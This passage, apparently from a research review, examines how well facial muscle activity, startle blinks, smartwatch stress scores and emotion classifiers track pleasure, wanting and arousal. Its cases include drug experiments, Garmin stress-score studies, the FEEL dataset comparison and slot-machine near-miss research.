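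When people know that an emotional picture is about to appear, their startle blinks get larger whether the picture will be pleasant or unpleasant. During anticipation, the blink therefore behaves more like a signal of arousal than of pleasantness.

### Face muscles before and after a reward

Korb and colleagues tested whether face muscles can separate wanting from liking. In rats, drugs that stimulate opioid receptors in certain parts of the brain increase the facial signs of enjoying food, while removing dopamine leaves those signs intact. The researchers therefore gave 131 volunteers a pill. Forty-two took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 44 naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which pill.

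The rewards were sips of sweet milk with different amounts of chocolate flavour, and gentle strokes on the forearm at different speeds. In each trial, volunteers learned which reward was on offer and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a handgrip, and the harder they squeezed, the better their chance of getting that reward instead of the one they liked least. After receiving a reward, they rated how much they liked it. Electrodes recorded muscle activity in the brow and cheek throughout.

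| | Placebo | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for milk (100 = strongest squeeze) | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Brow activity on the announcement of milk | 110.3 | 119.1 | 120.0 |
| Change in cheek activity per step of liking, while receiving a reward | +5.74 | +0.56 | −7.86 |

The dopamine blocker and the opioid blocker both reduced effort for milk and increased frowning when milk was announced. During the reward, greater liking went with more cheek activity on the placebo and less on the opioid blocker. Korb and colleagues conclude that dopamine and opioids both contribute to anticipation, but only opioids affect the facial expression of pleasure.

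The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The cheek result was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported a difference between the opioid blocker and the placebo. The slope for the opioid blocker differed from the placebo slope but not significantly from the dopamine blocker slope, so the experiment does not show that the two drugs act differently on the cheek. The researchers acknowledge that the study had too little statistical power to detect small effects.

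Neither drug changed the volunteers' ratings of wanting or liking, so the cheek result is hard to interpret. The opioid blocker may have reduced pleasure in a way that showed in the cheek but not in the ratings. Or it may have weakened the link between pleasure and smiling, leaving pleasure itself unchanged, as the ratings suggest. The experiment had no third measure of pleasure to distinguish these explanations.

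The results also show that face muscles respond to wanting. Before the volunteers squeezed the handgrip or tasted anything, their brows relaxed more when they wanted the reward more. When the reward was milk, their cheeks also became more active the more they wanted it. After they received milk, their brows again relaxed more when they liked it more. Korb and colleagues suggest that the early response reflects anticipated pleasure. Even so, a relaxed brow could mean either wanting or liking, and the researchers could separate the two only because they knew when each reward arrived. The smoker's brow at the train doors would be even harder to read, because her craving might relax it while her discomfort tightened it. The same problem arises when researchers record facial EMG in slot-machine players or startle blinks in people who crave a drug.

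### Smiles for other people

People use their faces to communicate, so a smile may depend on who is there as much as on how the person feels. *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion*, a 1992 review, reports that facial EMG varies with how social a stimulus is, as well as with how pleasant and intense it is. Someone who smiles politely at a rude customer or grins in frustration uses the same cheek muscle as someone enjoying a joke.

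Wołoszyn, Hohol and colleagues (2025) played people emotional voices, such as laughter and screams, and emotional instrumental sounds, such as happy or scary music. Listeners rated the two kinds of sound similarly for pleasantness and arousal, but only the voices reliably produced matching responses in the brow and cheek. A person could therefore enjoy instrumental music while an electrode on her cheek recorded very little.

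People also copy the expressions they see. In *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, Korb's team had volunteers watch faces change from angry to happy or from happy to angry. The volunteers' cheek muscles contracted and their brow muscles relaxed as the faces became happy, and the reverse happened as the faces became angry. The dopamine blocker amisulpride and the opioid blocker naltrexone did not change this mimicry. The team concluded that mimicry does not mainly come from a response to reward, so a viewer's smile at a smiling face on a screen is weak evidence of pleasure.

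Hiding a feeling causes the opposite error, although electrodes miss less than cameras because they can pick up slight muscle activity that matches a feeling even when the person is trying not to show it. But people can still influence the signal. When they try to reduce an unpleasant feeling, their brow activity and startle blinks change consistently across studies, while the effects on autonomic signals such as heart rate and skin conductance are small and inconsistent. Some of these volunteers were rethinking the event and others were only keeping a straight face, and a low brow reading cannot show which.

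The measures also work better for some people than for others. When researchers asked volunteers to imagine or pose happiness, sadness, anger and fear, facial EMG patterns separated the emotions by pleasantness in some volunteers but not all. In the film experiment by Bos and colleagues, students with low heart-rate variability at rest showed smaller differences in blink between pleasant and unpleasant clips than the others did. People who saw the same pictures on two occasions also showed poor stability in how the pictures affected their blinks. It is therefore risky to judge one person's enjoyment by a rule based on group averages.

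### Outside the laboratory

Makers of glasses, headsets and earpieces can place sensors close to the face muscles. In 2022, Gjoreski, Kiprijanovska and Stankoski published a test of a wearable device that recorded muscle activity in the brow, in the cheeks and around the eyes while 38 people watched 25 emotional videos in virtual reality. The researchers chose the videos and knew when each one started, so the test was much closer to a laboratory experiment than to an ordinary day. As of October 2026, published tests that compare such a device's readings with wearers' own reports of enjoyment over days of normal life are still hard to find.

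The act of eating would interfere with such a device. Korb and colleagues told volunteers not to swallow the milk until the main recording period had ended. Even so, average cheek activity was 265 while people received milk and 125 while they were stroked, although they liked the two about equally. Someone wearing cheek sensors at dinner would also be chewing, talking and smiling at other guests.

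The startle method is even less practical in daily life. In *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, volunteers heard 27 bursts of noise at 105 decibels while they looked at 45 pictures for six seconds each, or one burst for every ten seconds of viewing. Even at one burst a minute, a wearer would hear 960 in a 16-hour waking day. The bursts would spoil most of the pleasant moments the device was meant to measure, and wearers would soon learn to ignore the noise or take the device off.

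### When someone is paid to produce the signal

If an employer paid staff a bonus for cheek activity, as a measure of how much they enjoyed their work, the easiest way to earn it would be to smile. In a thesis by Kraft at the University of Kansas, volunteers held a smile or a neutral expression during stressful tasks. Positive feelings fell by 0.32 points among those who were unaware that they were smiling, compared with 0.65 points in the neutral group. Smiling seems to have softened the stress a little, but the smiling volunteers still felt less positive than before. It had no consistent effect on how strongly the heart and circulation reacted to the tasks, but it helped them return to normal afterwards.

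Other evidence suggests that moving the face has little effect on feelings. In *Restricting facial mimicry does not impair emotion recognition*, Wołoszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026) found that restricting volunteers' facial movements while they listened to voices and instrumental sounds did not change how they evaluated the sounds. Earlier studies had found that restricting the face made ratings more positive, so the question remains open. If the effect is as small as it appears, paying people to smile would make them smile much more but hardly increase their enjoyment.

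An app that chose material to maximise its users' cheek activity could raise it without paying them, by playing recorded laughter instead of music that people found equally pleasant, or by showing smiling faces for viewers to copy. An app that minimised the startle blink would favour erotic pictures, which produced the smallest blinks in the picture experiment. Users could also get a good score without looking at the pictures by wearing earplugs to muffle the startling noise.

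Brow activity is the best of the three measures, because it falls fairly steadily as pleasantness rises and few people think to fake it. But it would be easy to manipulate once money depended on it. Botulinum toxin, a common cosmetic injection, weakens the frown muscles for several months, so an employee who had it would have low brow readings on both good and bad days.

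## Smartwatch stress scores and emotion classifiers in daily life

About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* Many of these watches turn pulse readings into a stress score and show it to the wearer throughout the day. Researchers also train software to sort similar signals into pleasant and unpleasant states. Studies have compared both the stress scores and the software's output with what people report feeling.

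### How Garmin's stress score works

A Garmin watch combines heart rate, HRV and movement into a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. Garmin classifies 0 to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium stress and 76 to 100 as high stress. Firstbeat Technologies, which developed the algorithm, has described it in a white paper, but not in enough detail for others to reproduce it. According to Android Authority, the algorithm compares the wearer's current HRV with their own baseline, and lower variability means a higher score. Gizmodo quotes Garmin's advice to wear the watch as much as possible, especially during sleep, when stress is usually lowest. The watch gives no score during exercise or when it has too little data.

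Garmin's *Five Reasons You Don't Always Recognize Stress* presents the company's stress score as a way to discover stress that the wearer has not noticed, and suggests using it to guide lifestyle choices and daily decisions. The claim that the score detects unnoticed stress makes it hard to prove wrong. If a wearer has a high score during a dinner she is enjoying, Garmin can say that she is stressed without knowing it.

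### Asking students how they feel

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, they prompted the students by phone to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Psychologists call this method momentary self-report, or ecological momentary assessment. Of the 1,193 students who started, the researchers dropped those with too little data, leaving 781 for the analysis of tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

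For each survey, they averaged the watch's stress score over the surrounding half hour. They then fitted a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

watch score = student's baseline + effect of time of day + b × (reported stress − student's usual reported stress) + noise

The slope b averaged 0.49, meaning the watch score rose by about half a point for each point of stress a student reported above their usual level. If a student rated her stress 2 at lunch and 6 before a deadline, the model would predict a rise of only about 2 points out of 100. The score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, whatever the student reported. Reported stress explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in the score once the researchers left out time of day.

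The standardised slope was 0.026, so a rise of one standard deviation in reported stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch score. The table compares this with the results for tiredness and sleep. Garmin's "body battery" is a 0–100 score meant to show how much energy the wearer has left.

| Watch reading | Statement the student rated | Change in reading per point | Standardised slope | Share of students with a reversed link |
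|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress score | "I feel stressed right now" | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 35% |
| Body battery | "I feel tired right now" | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 17% |
| Hours asleep | "Last night, I slept well" | +20 minutes | 0.26 | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The slope for stress averaged 0.49 across students, with a standard deviation of 1.29. If the slopes followed a bell curve, zero would be 0.49 ÷ 1.29 = 0.38 standard deviations below the average, and about 35 per cent of students would have slopes below zero. Those students' watch scores would tend to fall when they felt more stressed, though often by a trivial amount.

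Press reports gave a smaller figure. The trade magazine FIT TECH quotes Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, as saying that "in a quarter of cases, the watch gave the opposite result". The figures probably differ because of shrinkage, a statistical adjustment. Each student's slope is a noisy estimate, so the model moves it towards the group average. The adjusted slopes therefore vary less than the true slopes are thought to. If the adjusted slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.73, a quarter of them would be negative. Fried may also have been counting something other than students. On either figure, a wearer cannot assume that a higher score means she feels more stressed.

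The link for sleep was ten times as strong, although the watch measured how long students slept and the question was about how well they slept. A wrist sensor can detect sleep because sleeping people lie still for hours, but feeling stressed has no such outward sign.

Siepe and colleagues repeated the stress analysis with averaging periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around and after each survey. The average slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. They suggest several reasons for the weak link. Excitement can raise heart rate and lower HRV just as distress does, and people may mean something by "stress" that the body does not reflect. The students also reported little stress, averaging 2.43 out of 7, which left little variation for the watch to match.

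The algorithm may also be part of the problem. About 57 per cent of scores fell between 0 and 25, and the distribution broke abruptly at 25, the top of the resting band. The researchers speculate that the algorithm may be designed to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If so, the scores are less accurate because they are partly designed to keep customers satisfied.

### Enthusiasm, exams and office work

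In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, van der Mee and colleagues asked about mood instead of stress, to test whether the score follows pleasantness. They surveyed 95 healthy students in the Netherlands five times a day for 28 days while the students wore a Garmin watch. The watch's stress score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with negative moods. It was lower when students felt calmer and more relaxed, and tended to be higher when they felt more enthusiastic. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading to consumers.

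Besides confusing excitement with stress, the score did not rise as much in tense moods as in enthusiastic ones, whereas a pure measure of arousal should rise equally in both. Van der Mee's team explains that the score depends on the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system, so it falls during relaxation and rises in any other state. That accounts for the results for calm and enthusiasm but not for the missing link with tension. The healthy students may have had too few very tense moments during the surveys for a link to appear.

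*Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues, 2023) compared an exam week, a known cause of stress, with an ordinary week for 83 first-year medical and biomedical students. The students wore a research wristband and answered six surveys a day. They reported more negative and less positive mood in the exam week. The researchers expected physiological arousal to rise, but it fell. An earlier version of the paper, *Using wearable biosensors and ecological momentary assessments* (2021), gives an estimate that works out to about a fifth fewer skin-conductance responses in the exam week. The highest heart rates were also lower, even after adjustment for movement, exercise and skin temperature.

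Within each week, skin conductance and heart rate rose when students felt positive, and some skin-conductance measures also rose when they reported stress. Negative mood had no clear link with any of the signals. Arousal was lower in the exam week, so a student trying to keep it low would have met that goal during exams. One possible explanation is that students had fewer exciting moments, but lower positive mood accounted for only about 7 per cent of the drop in the size of skin-conductance responses, leaving most of it unexplained.

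The wristband was also poor at measuring HRV, the signal that Garmin's score relies on. On average, it detected only 27 per cent of the intervals between heartbeats in the ten minutes before each survey, so the researchers used heart rate instead.

Martinez and colleagues (2022) found similar results among office workers. For *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, they collected 14,695 stress reports over eight weeks from 657 people who wore fitness trackers. HRV explained an average of 1 per cent of the variation in reported stress, and 2.2 per cent when the researchers used the whole period from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. About a year later, 327 of the same people spent a week reporting when the most stressful part of each day started and ended. HRV during those periods predicted stress less well than HRV across the whole working day.

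HRV in this group also predicted anxiety, negative mood and positive mood. It still predicted stress after the researchers controlled for those feelings, so it was not just a general sign of emotion. The link with stress was real but very small and, like the heart-rate difference in the picture experiments, of little use to an individual checking a smartwatch.

### The case for measuring physiological load

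Makers and reviewers of these devices reply that the scores are not supposed to measure feelings. In TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert*, a reviewer asked the in-app assistant of WHOOP, another wearable, whether its stress score was emotional or physiological. The answer was that the score reflects signals from the body, and that a hard workout, poor sleep or a cold can raise it. On this view, a high score during a party is correct because the heart is working harder.

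Siepe and colleagues accept part of this defence. They emphasise that their results do not make the score useless or wrong, since it may contain information that self-reports lack and may help predict later health. They cite a study by Guan and colleagues in which the same Garmin model recorded higher heart rates and stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch apparently detected physical strain that these wearers did not feel. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* (2026), for example, treats the Garmin score as a bodily outcome and measures positive and negative mood separately with questions.

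The defence works for researchers who know what the score measures, but less well for a customer who sees the word "stress" on her watch and decides to leave a party. The score may mislead even as a measure of strain. In an article from VU Amsterdam, van der Mee describes how her husband's heart rate rises with excitement when he plays a computer game. She says that brief excitement generally does the body no harm, while prolonged negative stress does. She also warns that many people believe the score and worry about it, which can make existing stress worse.

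A different label would prevent some of this confusion. Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* describes a similar feature that uses heart rate, sweat and skin temperature to detect "body responses", defined as moments of physical stress or excitement. The watch then prompts the wearer to record how she feels, which leaves her to judge whether the moment was pleasant. Wearers who only want a low score can still ignore the prompt.

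### What a classifier has to beat

Software might find a pattern linked to pleasantness that a single score misses. Researchers train a program called a classifier on recordings already labeled, for example, "pleasant" or "unpleasant", then test whether it can label new recordings. They often report the results as percentages, which mean little without a chance level, the score a program could get without using the signal.

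Martinez and colleagues describe three small studies that used HRV from wearables to classify stress. One, of 15 people, reached 56 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Another, of 35 people, reached 59 per cent, against 40 per cent for guessing among three levels of stress. The third, of 8 people, reached 78 per cent, but always answering "low" would have been right 59 per cent of the time because that share of the samples was low-stress. Among the 14,695 reports from office workers, 71 per cent were of no stress or very little, so a program that always gave that answer would look fairly accurate without using any heart data.

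A fair test also uses people whose data the program has not seen in training. Suppose Anna reports pleasant feelings nine times out of ten and has unusually dry skin. If half of her recordings are in the training data, the program can learn that dry skin means "pleasant" and score well on the other half by recognising her. It would then fail on a new wearer who has dry skin but is often unhappy.

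Tutunji and colleagues trained classifiers to tell students' exam weeks from ordinary weeks. Classifiers trained on a student's own data were wrong 36 per cent of the time with wristband signals, 33 per cent with mood ratings, and 30 per cent with both. Guessing would be wrong about half the time. Classifiers trained on other students' data did significantly worse. Even the personal classifiers may not have been detecting stress, because exam weeks also differ from ordinary weeks in timetable and perhaps in weather, which could affect the signals.

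### Nineteen datasets compared

The broadest recent test is *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gathered 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse recordings, most of them from wristbands, and trained 16 kinds of model to label each recording as high or low in arousal and positive or negative in valence. They tested the models on people left out of the training data. For most models, they trained on everyone except one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each participant.

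They report results as F1 scores. If a program is looking for pleasant moments, precision P is the share of the moments it marks as pleasant that really are pleasant, and recall R is the share of all pleasant moments that it finds. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

An F1 score of 1 is perfect, but the chance level depends on how common pleasant moments are. If 50 out of 100 moments are pleasant, a program that labels every moment pleasant has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If 80 are pleasant, the same program has an F1 of 0.89.

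The best models using skin conductance scored almost as well for valence (pleasantness) as for arousal, averaging 0.66 and 0.70 across the 19 datasets. The table shows the scores for six of them.

| Dataset | Recording | Source of the labels | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | reading, funny videos, stress test, meditation | the task | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| UBFC-Phys | rest, speech, arithmetic | the task | 0.45 | 0.76 |
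| VERBIO | public speaking | stress ratings | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| CASE | video clips | participants' ratings, split at the average | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| CEAP-360VR | virtual-reality clips | participants' ratings, split at the average | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DAPPER | five days of daily life | participants' ratings | 0.77 | 0.87 |

These are the highest scores among all the models tried on each dataset, so they overstate how well the method would work in practice, where a designer would have to choose one model before knowing which would do best. Singh and colleagues also rescaled each person's readings to that person's own lowest and highest values, which a new watch could not do on its first day.

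In six of the datasets, including CASE, CEAP-360VR and DAPPER, participants rated both their arousal and how pleasant they felt. The average score in these six was 0.74 for valence and 0.60 for arousal. People probably report pleasant states more often than unpleasant ones, which raises the score for answering "pleasant" every time. That is a likelier explanation for the gap than sweat being a better sign of pleasure than of arousal, which would contradict the picture experiments. DAPPER's valence score of 0.87 would be impressive if half of the reports were pleasant, but always answering "pleasant" would match it if about 77 per cent were.

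The comparison is cleaner for CASE and CEAP-360VR because Singh and colleagues labelled recordings as positive or negative depending on whether the ratings were above or below the overall average, which should make the two groups roughly equal in size. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and always answering "positive" about 0.67. The best models scored 0.54 and 0.62, the lowest valence scores of the six datasets.

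### Labels taken from the task

In many of the other datasets, nobody asked the participants how pleasant they felt, so Singh and colleagues inferred the labels from what people were doing or from other ratings. In one dataset of everyday activities, they labelled running and jumping as unpleasant and greeting someone as pleasant. In a dataset of film clips, they counted neutral clips as negative. These choices let them compare 19 different datasets, but a program that correctly detected a runner's enjoyment would be marked wrong.

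In four datasets (UBFC-Phys, VERBIO, a study of hospital nurses and a study of memory tasks), every high-arousal recording is labeled negative and every low-arousal recording is labeled positive. A program tested on them can therefore appear to detect displeasure when it detects only arousal.

These datasets also show that the scores are unstable. The arousal and valence labels divide the recordings in exactly the same way, so both should be equally easy to predict. Yet the best score in VERBIO was 0.83 for arousal and 0.40 for valence, while in UBFC-Phys it was 0.45 for arousal and 0.76 for valence. Differences this large must come from training and scoring rather than from the participants' bodies, so the small gap between the overall averages of 0.70 and 0.66 is almost no evidence of whether sweat follows arousal better than pleasantness.

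Stress experiments usually have the same design. They compare an unpleasant, arousing task with quiet rest, and a program that separates the two may be detecting nothing but arousal. Suppose a program measures arousal perfectly and labels every aroused person "unpleasant" and every calm person "pleasant". In an invented test with 40 people in each state, it would give these results:

| State | Program's answer | Correct |
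|---|---|---|
| Stressed by a speech | unpleasant | 40 of 40 |
| Resting comfortably | pleasant | 40 of 40 |
| Thrilled at a concert | unpleasant | 0 of 40 |
| Sad and listless | pleasant | 0 of 40 |

If researchers test the program only on stress and calm, it is 100 per cent accurate. If they also test it on excitement and sadness, it is 50 per cent accurate, the same as a coin toss. Detecting valence means telling stress from excitement, or calm from sadness, and comparing stress with rest tests neither.

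WESAD includes both stress and amusement, and models combining skin conductance and pulse reached 0.98 for valence on it. But each state came from one activity. A person giving a speech breathes and moves differently from one watching funny videos, so a program could learn to recognise the activity instead of the feeling.

WESAD also contains data from only 15 people, 12 of them men. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and found that half of them, 67, had used it. Repeated success on the same 15 people's recordings is weak evidence that these methods work for anyone else.

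Models trained on one kind of label can have difficulty predicting another. When Singh and colleagues trained models on datasets labeled by task or stimulus and tested them on datasets labeled by self-report, the best F1 was 0.63. Models trained on labels from expert observers did better, at 0.76. The experts used recordings of simulated job interviews and the participants' own accounts, so they had information about the situation that a wristband doesn't record.

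If a music app used such a classifier to choose songs, its choices would depend on how the training data were labelled. A model trained on UBFC-Phys would learn to associate sweating with displeasure, because the people who sweated were giving speeches and doing sums. The app would drop songs that thrilled the listener and keep those that left her unmoved. Another of the datasets, CLAS, includes video clips labelled either arousing and pleasant or unarousing and unpleasant. A model trained only on those clips would learn the opposite association, and the app would keep any song that made her sweat, including one she hated.

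## Slot machine near-misses: aroused, displeased and wanting to play on

A near-miss on a slot machine is a losing spin that looks almost like a win. Players can rate how much they liked a spin and how much they want to continue, while electrodes record their sweat, heartbeat and facial muscles. This lets researchers compare pleasure, desire and arousal within the same few seconds.

### A loss that looks like a jackpot

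On this invented three-reel machine, a player wins the jackpot when three sevens stop on the payline, the middle row.

| | Reel 1 | Reel 2 | Reel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | cherry | bar | **7** |
| **Payline** | **7** | **7** | cherry |
| Below the line | bar | cherry | bar |

In a near-miss, for example, two sevens land on the payline and the third stops one row too high. The player loses her whole bet, just as she would on a full miss, such as a cherry, a bar and a bell.

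A near-miss also does not help predict the next spin. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that the machine's program cycles through about 4.3 billion numbers, and the number it has reached when the player bets determines where the reels stop. Designers can make near-misses more common by assigning more of those numbers to the stops beside the jackpot symbol.

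Some regulators limit how often slot machines can show near-misses. *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2011) quotes Ontario's 2007 technical standards, which allow a jackpot symbol on a single-line game to appear next to the payline up to 12 times, on average, for every time it appears on the payline. If every stop on the reel were equally likely, it would appear next to the payline only twice for every time it appeared on it, once above and once below. The paper describes the cap as 12 times the chance rate, but it is six times if the rule counts both neighbouring positions. Queensland, in Australia, has banned the deliberate design of near-misses, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017).

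### Less pleasant, but a reason to continue

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a simpler machine with two reels of the same six symbols. On each of 60 spins, either the player or the computer chose a symbol on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. The player won 50 pence if it stopped on the matching symbol, and the spin was a near-miss if it stopped one position away. The researchers used the proportions that chance gives with six symbols, which are one win, two near-misses and three full misses in every six spins.

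After each spin, 40 student volunteers rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, they were less pleased after near-misses than after full misses but had a stronger desire to continue. When the computer had chosen it, near-misses reduced their desire to play.

Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a near-miss for a sign of growing skill. A basketball player can learn from a shot that hits the rim, and a gambler who has chosen her own symbol may feel that she is getting closer too. That would explain why choosing the symbol mattered even though it did not affect the odds.

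They also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near-misses activated parts of the ventral striatum and insula that wins also activated. Rats that lost dopamine in the striatum stopped pursuing rewards they still liked, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that near-misses may stimulate wanting without liking. The scans are consistent with that idea, but shared activity in a brain region cannot show whether a person is experiencing wanting or liking.

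### Sweat and heartbeat after a near-miss

Clark's group repeated the experiment in 2012 with 33 students and recorded their skin conductance and heart rate. The students again rated near-misses as less pleasant than full misses, and wanted to continue more after near-misses on spins where they had chosen the symbol. Skin conductance rose more after near-misses than after full misses, especially on those spins. Heart rate sped up more after near-misses than after any other outcome, including wins, even though the students liked near-misses least, so a faster pulse was not a sign of enjoyment in this experiment.

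Dixon and colleagues used a more realistic three-reel simulator. Their 65 players ranged from people who never played slot machines to problem gamblers. Each played 240 spins, including about 50 small wins and 24 near-misses with two sevens on the payline and a third just off it. For each spin, the researchers took the highest skin conductance between one and four seconds after the last reel stopped and subtracted the value at the start of that period.

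The average skin conductance response was 0.078 microsiemens after losses, 0.094 after wins and 0.868 after near-misses, about nine times the response to wins. The heart also slowed most after near-misses. Neither result differed significantly between novices and problem gamblers.

Dixon and colleagues argue that near-misses are frustrating, and that players spin again to escape the frustration. They reason that if players mistook near-misses for wins, near-misses should not be more arousing than wins. But the near-misses were close to a jackpot of 2,500 credits, while the ordinary wins paid 5, 15 or 25, and the researchers acknowledge that larger wins might have produced responses more like those to near-misses. They also did not ask players how each outcome felt, and instead inferred an unpleasant feeling from strong arousal, which the picture experiments showed is risky.

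The researchers also recorded pupil size but could not use it, because they could not match the near-miss displays, which were mostly red, with the differently coloured win and loss displays.

In *Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses*, a study of scratch cards, players rated small wins as the most arousing and most pleasant outcome. They rated near-misses as moderately arousing, but as the most unpleasant and frustrating. Heart rate was higher before both outcomes than before ordinary losses. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* describes a related experiment in which skin conductance rose as players uncovered one jackpot symbol and then another, before they knew whether they had won. Some of the arousal in a near-miss therefore comes from hope, and the frustration follows once the last symbol appears.

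### One symbol short or one symbol past

In *Mixed Emotions to Near-Miss Outcomes*, Sharman and Clark (2015) added facial electromyography to the two-reel game to find out whether near-misses felt good, bad or both. Their 77 volunteers were students with little gambling experience. Each paid 20 pence a spin from a £5 starting balance, and a win paid £1. Electrodes recorded activity in the brow muscle, which usually relaxes during pleasant events, and the cheek muscle, which usually contracts during them.

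The researchers also separated near-misses in which the winning symbol stopped just short of the payline from those in which it stopped one position past it. In the table, "pleased" runs from −100 to +100 and "continue" from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Pleased | Continue | Skin conductance | Cheek | Brow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +41.5 | 49.0 | highest | highest | lowest |
| Near-miss, one past | −45.8 | 41.9 | above full miss | above full miss | same as full miss |
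| Near-miss, one short | −37.8 | 45.4 | slightly above full miss (p = 0.06) | below full miss | same as full miss |
| Full miss | −38.4 | 41.9 | lowest | – | – |

Players disliked near-misses in which the symbol slipped past more than any other outcome, but these near-misses did not increase the desire to play compared with a full miss. Near-misses in which the symbol stopped short did increase it, but players disliked them no more than full misses. Averaging the two types makes near-misses appear both more unpleasant and more motivating, although neither type was both in this experiment. The results also count against the frustration account, because the most disliked near-miss did not raise the desire to play.

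Sharman and Clark suggest that players imagine different alternatives in the two cases. When the symbol stops short, players can easily imagine the reel moving one more step, and such thoughts tend to encourage action. When the symbol slips past, they have briefly seen a win and would have to imagine the reel running backwards to get it back.

The muscle recordings revealed little about what players felt. Activity in both muscles differed between wins and losses, but brow activity did not differ between the three kinds of loss. Players' ratings of those losses differed by only about 8 points on a 200-point scale, so the difference in feeling may have been too small to show in the brow. Cheek activity was misleading, because it was higher after the most disliked outcome than after a full miss. Strong displeasure can also activate the cheek, but it should have tightened the brow as well. Sharman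 and Clark suggest that players may have begun to smile when the winning symbol briefly reached the line. Skin conductance was also a poor guide, because it was higher after both the most liked and the most disliked outcomes than after a full miss.

The difference between stopping short and slipping past is not fully settled either. In the 2009 experiment, near-misses that slipped past were the ones that raised the desire to play, the opposite of the 2015 result. Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, tested 270 Swedes aged 18 to 22 and found the same pattern as Sharman and Clark. The differences in the desire to continue were reliable but small. On a scale from 0 to 10, it averaged 4.36 after a symbol stopped short, 4.11 after a full miss and 3.90 after a symbol slipped past.

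Hultman's experiment is the largest of these, and its overall averages show which parts of the original finding were replicated. It analyses fewer people for skin conductance (178) and for the later rise in heart rate (264).

| | Win | Near-miss | Full miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased with the result (0–10) | 8.23 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Want to continue (0–10) | 4.82 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| Skin conductance (log scale) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
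| Slowing of the heart, beats per minute | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.72 |
| Speeding up afterwards, beats per minute | 11.46 | 12.55 | 11.75 |

Near-misses were more arousing than full misses on all three bodily measures, but players liked both equally little. On average, they wanted to continue as much after one as after the other, and near-misses increased that desire only when the symbol stopped short. The heart sped up more after near-misses than after wins, although players rated wins more than six points higher. These results from a large sample therefore support the finding that near-misses raise arousal without raising pleasure, but not the claim that players like them less than full misses.

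Hultman and colleagues note that their players gave all their ratings after the outcome and may have grown bored over 60 spins, which could have hidden small differences in feeling. Equipment failure removed every player with a high problem-gambling score from the skin-conductance analysis, so that result applies mainly to young adults with lower scores.

Heart rate slows for a second or two after the outcome of a spin and then speeds up, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagree. A study that concentrates on the first few beats can find slowing while another finds speeding up. Of six heart-rate studies in Barton's review, two found slowing after near-misses, two found speeding up and two found no effect. Detez, Greenwood and colleagues (2019), in *A psychophysiological and behavioural study of slot machine near-misses*, put 60 adults in a virtual-reality casino and found that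 heart rate rose after both near-misses and other losses. They caution that the ordinary losses in their experiment may have looked like subtler near-misses.

### Losses disguised as wins

Modern machines let players bet on many lines at once, which makes possible another misleading outcome that researchers call a loss disguised as a win. Barton and colleagues give the example of a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in all, and wins 30 credits. She has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win.

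In a 2010 experiment by Dixon's group, skin conductance rose after wins and after disguised losses, but not after ordinary losses. A later experiment found that the response grew with the amount paid back, whether or not that amount covered the bet. However, a third experiment found no effect of disguised losses on skin conductance. Three studies of heart rate had inconsistent results.

Unlike near-misses, disguised losses may be enjoyable. In the only study in Barton's review that measured their effect on feelings, players who had disguised losses without near-misses reported more enjoyment and motivation than players who had no disguised losses. When a game contained both, disguised losses strengthened players' negative reaction to near-misses. If the first result holds up, a rise in skin conductance after a disguised loss would accompany some pleasure, but the pleasure would come from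 mistaking a loss for a win. In five studies, players overestimated how often they had won, and in two of them the machine's sounds contributed to the error. Even an accurate measure of enjoyment would not reveal this mistake or show whether the game was fair to players.

### Do near-misses make people play longer?

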